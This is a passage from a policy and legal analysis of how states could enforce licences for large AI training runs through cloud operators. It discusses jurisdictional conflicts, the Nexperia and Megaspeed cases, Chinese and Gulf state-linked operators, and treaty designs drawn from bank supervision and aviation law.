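In 2021, the appeals court examined Chinese law for itself and again decided for the manufacturers, by two votes to one. It found a true conflict and thought the other comity factors also favoured dismissal, since Chinese companies had fixed the prices in China. Jones Day's *Second Circuit Once Again Overturns on Comity Grounds Multimillion Dollar Price-Fixing Judgment* (2021) explains that the ruling, which cancelled a $148 million judgment, made the argument easier to use. A company must still prove that the two laws conflict, but it no longer has to show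 that the foreign state would have punished it for disobeying. The ruling binds only federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The dissenting judge did not think Chinese law had required the price-fixing. *Divined Comity*, a law review article, criticises the majority's decision on legal and policy grounds.

There seem to be no reliable figures on how often these arguments succeed. Lawyers keep citing the Venezuelan and vitamin C cases, which suggests that clear victories are uncommon. A cloud firm should therefore get B's order in writing, ask B's government to explain the penalty to the court, and keep proof that it asked for an exemption.

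Even then, relying on the vitamin C ruling in a licensing case would be risky. The harm there was a higher price, which a court could measure in dollars. A judge would be more reluctant to excuse a training run that might produce a dangerous model. Congress could also remove most of the judge's discretion by stating in the licensing law that a foreign order is no defence. B's courts would have no reason to follow that law, so the firm could lose in both countries.

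### How firms handle the conflict

The easiest solution is usually for the firm to seek a waiver, asking B for permission to refuse the customer or A for permission to serve it. Even an unsuccessful request helps to show good faith. In the Rallye case, the appeals court noted that companies owned by the French state were very well placed to get a waiver, but it had no evidence that they had asked for one. The Chinese law firm Fangda Partners, like JunHe, recommends seeking exemptions rather than refusing automatically.

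A firm can also separate its subsidiary, as some sovereign clouds do, so that the subsidiary follows B's law and the parent follows A's. But if the aim is to stop unlicensed runs, separation gives B most of what it wants.

Some firms refuse a type of customer everywhere. In September 2025, the American AI developer Anthropic stopped offering its models to companies more than half owned by firms from China and other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operated. A cloud firm could refuse unlicensed training runs in the same way. This would keep its rules simple and stop refused customers from switching to another of its data centers. But it would expose the firm to a claim in any country that required it to serve the customer, and after *Bank Melli* an EU court might ask whether the policy was the firm's own.

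Leaving the country ends the conflict but is expensive. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Dutch parent of the Russian internet company Yandex decided to sell its Russian businesses, and it completed the sale in July 2024 for about $5.4 billion. Russian rules required a price at least 50% below market value. The parent kept some international businesses and became Nebius, which now rents out AI chips. The data centers in Russia went to the new owners, who have little reason to obey a Western licensing law.

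### Nexperia: two states and one chipmaker

The fight over Nexperia shows what can happen when neither state gives way. Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and grew out of Philips, makes simple chips for cars and other products. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia made silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then sent them to Asia to be cut, packaged and tested. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) reports that about 70% of its shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China.

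The United States, a chip-supplier state, was also involved. It had put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended the list to subsidiaries, which put Nexperia at risk of being included.

The next day, the Dutch economics minister issued an order under a law on the availability of goods, which let the minister block harmful decisions at Nexperia. According to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament, Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign company that he controlled. The ministry denied that it had taken control of Nexperia.

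Some of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. In October 2025, the Chamber suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a deciding vote and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer run it. The Chamber acted under company law, much as the French court had at Fruehauf-France.

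China responded on 4 October by requiring export licences for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Some customers ran out of chips and had to stop production. China later began to let shipments through, and on 19 November the Dutch minister suspended his order to help the talks. But the court's measures remained in force, so Wingtech did not regain control.

Nexperia was splitting by February 2026, when the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and described a rift between the company's Chinese divisions and its European and Southeast Asian ones (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). Wingtech complained that the Dutch company had stopped taking its instructions and had stopped sending wafers to China, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). The Chinese side found other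 suppliers and restarted the Dongguan plant.

In May, Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, sued Nexperia and its managers in a Dongguan court for 8 billion yuan (over $1 billion) and the return of its control over the company. China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) reports that Wingtech accused them of carrying out "discriminatory restrictive measures" imposed by the Dutch. The managers were therefore being sued in China for obeying a Dutch court. *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (Wang, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in July to encourage the companies to talk. But in August the Dongguan court froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries.

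The two courts then issued conflicting orders. On 2 November, the Dongguan court issued an order that Wingtech could use to stop Nexperia from selling assets and intellectual property. Nine days later, the Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech from using it. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech also had to withdraw two of its Chinese claims within seven days, and that its fines could reach €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that Nexperia has meanwhile sued Wingtech in the Netherlands for damages it puts at $2 billion.

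Wingtech says the court-appointed officials have proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep Nexperia's Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of the rest. The officials deny trying to divide Nexperia, but say its Chinese subsidiaries have in effect already separated.

So far, each state has kept control of the operations on its own territory. The Netherlands could take control of the headquarters from its Chinese owner but could not make the Dongguan plant follow the headquarters' orders. A cloud firm might divide in a similar way, with the parent keeping the management software (the control plane) and the host state keeping the building and chips. The Dongguan plant could buy wafers from another supplier, but a host state that seized a data center would lack the management software, which could give the headquarters state an advantage for weeks or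 months.

### How the orders would play out for states A and B

In the example of the unlicensed run, the parent company and the control-plane engineers are in A, the data center is in B, the chip technology comes from C, and the customer is from D.

If A requires the check and B has no rule on it, A's order will probably prevail, provided A's law clearly covers foreign data centers and the customer's contract allows the refusal. The subsidiary can refuse the customer without breaking any law in B, and A can fine the parent if the subsidiary does not refuse. To carry out the refusal, the engineers in A only need to leave the chips unassigned. The customer may hold a permit from D, but A decides whether to recognise it. D could retaliate only if the firm had staff, assets or customers in D.

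If B requires the check and A has given no order, B's order should prevail, with less room for legal argument, because the data center is on B's territory and the subsidiary is incorporated there. If the parent told the subsidiary to serve the customer anyway, its managers could lawfully refuse. B could fine the subsidiary, prosecute its managers or suspend its operating licence. The main danger is that engineers in A could assign the chips without B's officials ever finding out.

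The hardest case is when A requires the licence check and B forbids the subsidiary to refuse the customer. Each state's courts will start from that state's own law. B's court could order the subsidiary to serve the customer and fine it for every day of delay. In A's courts, the parent could argue that B had compelled its subsidiary to comply. The 1987 Restatement supports that defence, because under it a state generally may not forbid conduct in another country that the law there requires.

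But the same principle can favour A. If only engineers in A can assign the chips, B is demanding that people in A do something A forbids, and B cannot arrest them or enter their office. A firm with a central control plane and most of its business in A would probably obey A at first, so the run would not start. C could strengthen A's position by making future chip supplies depend on the check.

B's order would probably prevail if local staff could assign the chips without the parent's help. B's police and courts could act against those staff, and the parent would have a more convincing compulsion defence in A. B could make local staff self-sufficient over time by replacing the foreign software. If B were a very large market, the firm might give way to B much sooner, or ask A for an exemption.

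When A and B merely require different licences, the customer will usually need both, and the stricter rule will prevail. If the threshold is 10^25 operations in A and 10^26 in B, a run of 5 × 10^25 needs only A's licence, and a run of 2 × 10^26 needs both. The firm must turn away a customer with only B's licence, because B has permitted the run but has not ordered the firm to host it. Either government can therefore block a run that needs both licences.

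That would change if B's law entitled every licence holder to service, since the firm would then face the same true conflict as under a ban on refusals. The two licences could also have incompatible conditions. A might license only developers who let its inspectors test the model, while D forbade its developers to show their models to foreign officials. The customer could not lawfully get A's licence, but the firm could still obey every state by refusing the run. A safety regulator might welcome that result, though a developer with B's approval could reasonably call it unfair. The two states could avoid it with a treaty recognising each other's licences.

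## Chinese and other state-linked cloud operators

If Alibaba runs a data center in Jakarta, its headquarters state is China, so the United States has no American parent company through which to give orders. Indonesia could use its own law to require the data center to check AI licences, and China could impose the same requirement through Alibaba's managers in Hangzhou. The United States would have to rely mainly on its control of the chips. It has a similar problem with other state-linked operators, which are cloud firms that a government owns, controls or can direct under their home law. Humain, for example, belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

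### What Chinese firms own and rent abroad

Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei run at least 17 AI regions outside China, according to the Oxford census. The companies' own totals are larger because they include regions in China and regions without AI chips. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was not in the census and does not publish a comparable figure.

| Company | Cloud regions worldwide, by its own count in 2025 | Some locations outside China |
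|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 29 | Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Japan, Germany, Mexico |
| Tencent | 21 | Singapore, Indonesia, South Korea, Germany, Brazil |
| Huawei | More than 30 | Singapore, Thailand, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Mexico |
| ByteDance | No comparable figure | Malaysia, Norway, Ireland |

The companies often lease their buildings. TikTok, for instance, rents space in Norway from the data-center landlord Green Mountain. But in their own cloud regions, the companies control the servers and the software that assigns servers to customers, so a duty to check licences would fall on them as operators.

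Chinese operators also rent computing power from other firms, in which case the duty to enforce an AI licence would fall first on the supplier. Nobody seems to publish a total for this rented capacity. It probably includes most of the best American chips that Chinese firms use abroad, because they need an export licence to buy such chips themselves.

The most detailed figures come from Megaspeed, which bought Nvidia chips and rented them out. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes internal records that Reuters reviewed. They cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 worth $13.3 billion. Some of the largest involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore.

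The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists two refundable deposits by Apex from March 2025: $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, roughly the price of a full rack of 72 chips. If the 440 systems were full racks, they would hold about 31,700 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in about six weeks, so this rental alone could support a training run that needs an AI licence.

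But the chips may never have arrived. The $13.3 billion includes loans and overlapping deals, and Reuters could not establish which orders Megaspeed fulfilled or who used the machines. The records do not show any hardware reaching China.

### Who owns and controls Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) traces its later owners. In March 2023, Megaspeed took its current name and passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is another name for Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's managing director until that November. Swiftdata, a new Singapore company, then became the sole owner. A Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, is the only director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. When reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address, they found an interior design firm.

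News reports disagree about who controls Swiftdata. CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) calls Huang the controlling shareholder, but Reuters describes Megaspeed as a firm she once controlled. The company says she left in August 2025.

Alibaba has a financial hold over Megaspeed's equipment without being its registered owner. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, pledged equipment and intellectual property to Apex in June 2024, according to Cheong and Liang (2026), *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. Apex could claim them if Speedmatrix broke certain obligations. The pledge was still active in November 2026.

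On the day of the pledge, Apex paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in advance, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba described the payment as a deposit, which is common when a new cloud firm needs a guaranteed customer before it buys chips. Even an ordinary deposit can give a customer influence, particularly if the operator could not have bought its chips without it.

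The investigations are unfinished. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and Justice now leads a criminal one. On 23 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four Megaspeed subsidiaries on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say any had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Singapore is continuing its own investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

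CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A census could show whether any hardware is missing, but an AI licensing regulator would also need to know who had used the chips. That may be difficult even with honest records. Megaspeed has a contract with the Malaysian landlord YTL for 96 megawatts of data-center capacity. Speedmatrix bought the servers, and Megaspeed sold computing power to Apex. Apex could have passed that computing power to other parts of Alibaba or to Alibaba's customers, so Megaspeed might know only that Apex had booked the machines.

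A licensing law should therefore cover every company that divides up computing power in such a chain, including the one that deals directly with the AI developer. Otherwise a Chinese cloud firm could show its supplier that it is a legitimate business and then let an unlicensed developer use the chips.

### Five ways to link a firm to a state

A government that wants special rules for Chinese operators must first decide which operators count as Chinese. Place of incorporation is easy to check but unreliable, because the parent companies of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are all registered in the Cayman Islands.

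The location of the headquarters is more useful, because a government can most easily put pressure on senior managers who live and work in its territory. But a company can move its headquarters and leave many of its engineers behind. Looking for the ultimate parent prevents a Chinese firm from passing as foreign through a subsidiary such as Apex, but only if regulators can identify the parent, which is difficult in Swiftdata's case.

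Exporters can check whether a firm meets an ownership threshold, but ownership can be a misleading guide to state control. ByteDance has said that global investors own about 60% of it, and Tencent's largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch investment company. The Chinese government still has power over both firms. In 2021, a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got one of its three board seats.

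Companies can also arrange their shareholdings to stay below an ownership threshold. A 2024 US law aimed at TikTok treated an app company as under a foreign adversary's control if owners from that country held at least 20%. ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake in the joint venture that took over TikTok's American business in January 2026.

Practical control is the best test for AI licensing because it identifies who can start or stop a training run. That power can come from shares, but also from a loan, a supply contract or the management software. Practical control is also the hardest kind to prove, because the evidence is in private contracts and computer systems.

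The result for a joint venture or reseller often depends on the test used. In Saudi Arabia, Alibaba sells cloud services through a joint venture majority-owned by Saudi investors, but the service uses Alibaba's technology. The table compares two real companies with two invented ones.

| Operator | Incorporated in China? | Ultimate parent in China? | At least half owned by companies on the Entity List? | Practical control from China? |
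|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apex | No | Yes, Alibaba | No, though Apex itself is listed | Yes, through Alibaba |
| Megaspeed | No | Unclear | Yes, by Swiftdata; Megaspeed is also listed | Disputed; Apex has a claim on some equipment |
| A Malaysian joint venture, 60% local and 40% Huawei, that uses Huawei's software | No | No | No, if the local owner is not listed | Probably, if Huawei's staff run the software |
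| A Singaporean-owned reseller with one large Chinese customer | No | No | No | Possibly, through the customer's contract |

The reseller is the most awkward case because its owners are independent, but it will be reluctant to refuse computing jobs from a customer that provides nearly all its revenue. A regulator could require it to report any customer that books more than half its chips, which would reveal the dependence without a debate over nationality.

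### The 50 percent affiliates rule

In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. Until then, the restrictions did not automatically cover a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries, so a listed firm could set up a new company and buy through it until BIS noticed.

BIS added together the stakes of different listed owners, so the restrictions applied to a data-center company if Huawei held 30% and another listed firm held 20%. They did not apply if Huawei held 49% and no other owner was listed, although exporters had to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign.

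An indirect stake could count for more than the owner's economic share, because BIS followed the Treasury's practice of counting the whole stake of a majority-owned company. If Huawei owned 60% of a holding company that owned half of a data center, for example, the data center would meet the 50% threshold even though Huawei's economic share would be only 30%.

BIS soon suspended the rule. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce with China. The November rule on remote access left the suspension in place, but it uses its own test, based on a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent, so it doesn't depend on the 50% threshold.

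The suspension may matter for Megaspeed. Cheong and Liang report that its 2024 accounts listed seven subsidiaries, but BIS named only four in November 2026. If the other three still exist, the affiliates rule will restrict them automatically from 11 January unless BIS extends the suspension again. For now, BIS would have to list them by name or show that a sale to one of them was really for a listed company.

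The affiliates rule also applies only down the ownership chain. It would cover any company that Apex owned, but not Apex's parent, Alibaba, or Alibaba's other subsidiaries. An AI licensing law could use a similar ownership threshold to identify an operator's subsidiaries, but it should not rely on that alone. The hypothetical Malaysian joint venture would not meet a 50% threshold even if Huawei's engineers chose every customer.

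### What China can require of its firms abroad

China can order Alibaba to check AI licences in Jakarta, much as the United States can give orders to Microsoft. The Chinese government can regulate the parent company, fine it and question its managers. It also has less formal powers, because large Chinese companies have Communist Party committees, and the party and government choose the senior executives of state-owned ones.

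China also supervises its companies' foreign investments. Under 2018 rules, companies must register many overseas projects or get approval for them, including those carried out through offshore companies they control. Officials could make a licence-check system a condition of approving a new data center abroad. For existing sites, they would probably need a new law or a direct instruction to the parent company.

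The Chinese government has shown that it will also assert authority over firms that have left the country. The AI start-up Manus moved from China to Singapore and then agreed to be acquired by Meta. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced a review of the deal under laws on export controls, technology exports and foreign investment. In April, regulators prohibited the acquisition and told the companies to undo it.

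Foreign governments worry most about the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. China could use this law to obtain a customer's records from Alibaba, or to tell Alibaba to keep a training run secret from the host state. The article does not explicitly apply abroad, but the parent company and its staff in China would find it hard to refuse.

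China's consent to an AI licensing system would therefore add a great deal. China could instruct the parent companies, let them release records and refrain from using Decree 835, its blocking law, against them. It could also regulate Chinese firms as customers. If China forbade Alibaba to train an unlicensed model anywhere, Alibaba would break Chinese law by training one on chips rented from a Malaysian operator, even though China had no authority over the operator.

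China's consent would not prove that it was enforcing the duty. A government might exempt a developer that worked with its army, and could order the cloud firm to keep this secret. Other states would have the same reason to doubt an American assurance about a computing run for the Pentagon. They would need some way to check the operator's records against its chips and electricity use.

### Huawei's Ascend chips and American control

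American control of chips is strongest when an operator needs more from Nvidia. It is much weaker when the operator uses Huawei's Ascend accelerators, because the United States cannot cut off supplies, repairs or software updates that come from China.

BIS has tried to assert control over Ascend chips through the FDPR, its rule on foreign products made with American technology. Its May 2025 guidance named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasoned that their makers had probably used American software or equipment without a required export licence. On this view, a Malaysian operator that knowingly used the chips could be liable even if it had never bought anything from an American company.

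BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon replaced that wording with a warning about the risk of a violation. The new wording was less provocative but rested on the same legal argument.

Malaysia's reaction suggests that a warning can still have some effect. A week after the guidance, a deputy minister announced a plan to deploy 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026 as part of a national AI project. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day, and the trade ministry described the project as private. The government may have wanted to protect its access to American chips, or the minister may have spoken too soon.

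That pressure would be much weaker on an operator that used only Chinese equipment and had no American customers. BIS could put it on the Entity List, but the operator would lose little. American officials could prosecute any of its managers who travelled to a cooperative country. Otherwise, the United States would need the host state or China to stop an unlicensed run.

Ascend chips are powerful enough for this to matter. A 910C performs about 8 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second at its rated speed. At 40% of that speed, about 40,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, compared with 32,000 Nvidia H100s. In practice, the gap could be wider, because keeping so many chips working together is harder with less mature software.

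Production has been the main limit. In June 2025, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would stay in China. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. A 40,000-chip cluster would take about 7% of that. Huawei could supply such a cluster abroad, but that would leave fewer chips for Chinese developers who already have trouble getting enough.

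As its chip exports grow, China could become the chip-supplier state for some data centers and attach its own conditions. If Huawei also supplied the cloud software, China could have leverage over the same data center through its parent company, its chips and the people who operate it.

### How the Gulf states got American chips

The United States has been more willing to supply state-linked operators in the Gulf, in return for promises about security. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. American officials worried about the company's ties to China. By early 2024, G42 had agreed to remove Huawei equipment, and its investment fund had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance.

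In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed a binding agreement on security and responsible use, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. They have not published the full text, so outsiders cannot tell how well the agreement would catch an unlicensed training run.

The agreement addressed a weakness in the host state's position. Other governments might doubt the independence of a UAE regulator that had to inspect a company chaired by the national security adviser. Microsoft could provide a partial check, particularly where its own software assigned the chips. But Microsoft is also an investor that wants the business to grow, so it cannot replace an independent inspector.

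Later deals used similar methods on a larger scale. In May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and where American companies would operate the data centers. That September, the Commerce Department allowed Microsoft to ship chips with the combined computing power of 60,400 Nvidia A100s to the UAE. In November, it approved direct chip sales to G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting conditions.

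The two countries' access to chips remained restricted after these approvals. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule restored earlier export-licence requirements for several country groups, including the one that contains the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The rule's exemption for American firms covers only the five newly restricted countries, so Microsoft apparently still needs an export licence for chips going to Abu Dhabi.

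The Gulf operators have a strong reason to keep their promises, because the United States can refuse the next shipment. Megaspeed has no such reason while it is on the Entity List. BIS reviews applications to supply it under a presumption of denial, so it would probably gain nothing by behaving better until BIS agreed to remove it from the list. To enforce an AI licence, BIS should offer listed operators an incentive to comply, such as renewed chip supplies after inspectors confirm their owners and customers.

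### When a state-owned operator claims immunity

A government-owned cloud operator might claim state immunity, which generally protects one state from another's courts. Most countries now make an exception for commercial activity, such as selling cloud services, so their courts would normally treat the operator like any other seller.

Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, courts decide whether an activity is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), Argentina had postponed payments on bonds it had issued during a currency crisis. It argued that it was protecting its economy, but the Supreme Court held that issuing bonds was commercial because private companies do it too. By that reasoning, renting chips to a drug company would be commercial even if a government did it to build a national AI industry.

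The case must also have a connection with the United States. Conduct abroad qualifies if it is connected with commercial activity abroad and has a direct effect in the United States. The claim in Weltover met this test because some payments were due in New York. An American regulator would find the test harder to meet for a training run in Riyadh for a Saudi customer, unless the model had already caused harm in the United States.

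Most Chinese cloud firms could not claim immunity in American courts. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a company gets this protection through state ownership only if the state holds most of its shares directly, not through another company. Alibaba and Tencent have mainly private shareholders. Humain's immunity would depend on whether a judge treated Saudi Arabia's wealth fund as part of the state or as a separate company.

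China used to claim that states had absolute immunity, but since January 2024 its law has included an exception for commercial activity. Chinese judges consider the purpose of an act as well as its nature. They might therefore give more protection to a foreign ministry of defence that trained a model for its army than to a state firm that rented chips to the public.

Winning a judgment would not guarantee payment, because immunity rules protect state property from seizure more strongly than they protect states from lawsuits. A court might be able to seize a commercial bank account, but not an embassy's account or a military computer. Immunity would still be a minor obstacle for BIS, which can refuse an export licence without suing anyone and could require a state-owned operator to waive immunity as a condition of receiving chips.

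### Excluding state-linked operators or inspecting them

Some governments would prefer to keep Chinese and other state-linked operators out of AI licensing by denying them advanced chips and forbidding them to host large runs. The argument for exclusion is that a licence check depends on records the operator controls, and an operator whose government can order it to lie might give inspectors false ones. If the deception worked for three months, the developer could finish the model and copy it to another country, and a fine would not reverse that.

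Exclusion would also be simpler than monitoring in some cases. An inspector can see from a company register that Alibaba owns Apex, whereas working out what 30,000 chips are doing takes skill and continuous access. The Megaspeed case shows the risk of relying on later investigation. American officials began investigating the company in 2024, and by December 2026 the public still had no reliable account of who had used the machines.

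But the same case shows that exclusion is not simple when the owners are hidden. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the chips Megaspeed already had could keep running. Excluded firms could also buy from resellers or use Huawei's hardware, which would leave the United States with less information about them and less influence over them.

Equal treatment would put the same duty on Alibaba, Amazon and Humain and give inspectors the same access to all three. China would be more likely to agree to this, since it would gain little from a system that shut out its own cloud firms. Equal treatment is also more consistent, because American companies are exposed to orders from their home government too, and an American developer could train a dangerous model without a licence just as a Chinese one could.

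Inspectors would need to count chips, compare usage logs with electricity records and interview staff without a company minder, rather than rely on the operator's own reports. China's 2022 agreement on audit inspections suggests that it can accept intrusive checks when refusing would be damaging enough. AI inspections would be more sensitive, however, because they could reveal military work or help a competitor.

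The better starting point is to give every operator the same duty to accept inspections, provided that one that refuses loses access to new chips and large customers. An operator with unknown owners, or one whose home state has not joined the licensing agreement, should still be inspected more often and get approval before each large run. If it will not disclose its owners, the host state should not let it host such runs at all.

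## How a treaty could divide duties between headquarters and host states

If American, Chinese and Gulf operators all had to accept inspections, a treaty could settle in advance which government sends the inspectors. Its members would first agree on what needs a licence, for example any training run above 10^26 operations. They could then assign enforcement to the host state, to the headquarters state, to both, or to the host state with the headquarters state acting only if the host doesn't.

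| Design | Who writes the operator's rule | Who inspects | Who punishes | At a site in a non-member state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host leads | The host | Host officials | The host, through the subsidiary and its permits | No state has a duty to check |
| Headquarters state leads | The headquarters state, for the whole group | Its own officials, who need the host's consent to enter | The headquarters state, through the parent | The parent keeps its duty, but the host can refuse entry and forbid compliance |
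| Both enforce | Each state, to a common minimum | Both, together or separately | Either, with credit for a fine already paid | The headquarters state acts alone |
| Headquarters state as backup | The host, with a matching law ready in the headquarters state | The host, then the headquarters state if the host fails | The same order | The headquarters state acts from the start |

If a treaty put host states in charge, each would apply the same rules to every operator on its territory. If Malaysia joined, its officials would check Microsoft, Alibaba and local firms under one law, even if the United States and China stayed out. But a developer could avoid the checks by renting Microsoft's chips in a country outside the treaty. If the treaty put headquarters states in charge instead, and the United States joined, American firms would have to enforce the licence in every country where they operate.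 However, a firm based in a non-member state could still run an unchecked data center inside a member state.

If both states enforce the licence, they close these two gaps, but they need two sets of inspectors and may give conflicting orders. Having the headquarters state step in only when the host fails avoids some of the duplication. Someone must then decide quickly whether the host has failed, because a large training run may last only three months. If neither state has joined the treaty, members can do little except refuse to sell chips to the site or buy what it produces.

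### Bank supervision before and after BCCI

Bank supervisors have the longest experience of sharing this kind of work. In 1975, a year after the German bank Herstatt failed, the Basel Committee of central banks and supervisors drew up an agreement known as the Concordat. A later version, *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983), starts from the principles that no foreign bank establishment should escape supervision and that the supervision should be adequate.

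The Concordat divides bank supervision by legal form and by subject. The parent's supervisor is mainly responsible for a foreign branch's solvency, and it shares responsibility for a subsidiary's solvency with the host country's supervisor. The host's supervisor normally takes the lead on liquidity, a bank's ability to pay its debts as they fall due, because it knows the local money market. The parent's supervisor also examines the group's business worldwide.

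An AI treaty could copy this split. Host officials would count the chips and compare the operator's records with its electricity use. The headquarters state would add up each customer's computing across all the firm's data centers. This would reveal a developer who had divided a training run between the firm's sites in Germany and Malaysia.

The Concordat also contains a backup rule for inadequate supervision. If the host's supervision is inadequate, the parent's supervisor should extend its own as far as is practical or discourage the bank from continuing to operate there. If the parent's supervision is inadequate, the host should discourage or forbid the bank's operations, or attach conditions to them. But these were only recommended guidelines, and the Basel Committee acknowledged that bank secrecy laws could keep information from the parent's supervisor.

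The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) took advantage of these weaknesses. It had a holding company in Luxembourg, its main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers in London. It operated in about 70 countries, and no supervisor had a clear view of the whole group. Several supervisors began meeting to discuss BCCI in the late 1980s, but they did not close it until July 1991, after its auditors reported widespread fraud.

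The Basel Committee's *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups* (1992) turned some of the guidelines into standards that supervisors expected each other to meet. A capable home supervisor must oversee the whole group and be able to get information from its foreign offices. Both the home and host supervisors must consent before a bank opens a foreign establishment. If a bank's home supervision does not meet these standards, the host can restrict the bank or keep it out.

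This approach is still in use. The current Basel principle on cooperation between home and host supervisors, as reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, took effect in April 2024 and lists the 1983 Concordat as a reference. But the standards could not ensure that every home state was able to meet its duties. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki failed in October 2008, its British branch held the savings of about 300,000 people. Iceland was the home supervisor, and Iceland's deposit insurance fund could not repay them. Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the bank's assets.

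Requiring consent from both states would be especially useful for AI licences, because either could object before the chips arrived. Late intervention is less useful for AI than for banking, because no regulator could recover every copy of a model that a developer had already sent abroad, whereas Britain could still recover money from Landsbanki.

### Moving a duty between states: aircraft

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the state that registers an aircraft must oversee its airworthiness and license its crew. These duties are harder to carry out when an airline leases an aircraft from another country and flies it far from the registering state's inspectors. Article 83 bis lets that state transfer some or all of them to the state where the airline is based.

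Vaugeois (2026) explains in *Article 83 bis and the Registration of Aeronautical Agreements* that an Article 83 bis agreement transfers duties rather than delegating them, so the registering state is no longer responsible for them. Other parties must recognise the change once the two states have either notified them directly or registered and published the agreement through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The aeroplane carries a certified summary of the agreement so that a foreign inspector can see whose certificates to accept.

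A similar clause would help a small host state that could not afford its own AI inspectors. The state could transfer responsibility for the licence check at an American-run data center to the United States for a fixed period, with a right to end the arrangement. The agreement would name the site, the operator and the duties, and a public register would show other members which government was responsible.

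States have been slow to use Article 83 bis. ICAO's assembly approved it in 1980, but it took effect only in 1997 and now has 182 parties. In a paper for a 2013 meeting, ICAO reported that 68% of the parties had not changed their main aviation laws and procedures to allow for transfers. Most of the agreements its auditors had reviewed did not transfer any of the duties the article covers. States had registered 412 agreements by the end of 2016, which an ICAO manual calls "relatively few", according to GlobalSpec. An AI treaty should therefore require each member to change its law before giving or receiving a duty.

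A registering state can also lose control of an aircraft it still oversees. In early 2022, Russian airlines were flying more than 700 aircraft registered in Bermuda under an Article 83 bis agreement. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Bermuda decided that sanctions prevented it from overseeing the aircraft's safety, and it suspended their airworthiness certificates. Russia put many of the aircraft on its own register and kept them flying. A host state could likewise replace a foreign inspector's certificate with its own and keep a data center running, if it could operate the software.

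### Inspecting foreign ships in port

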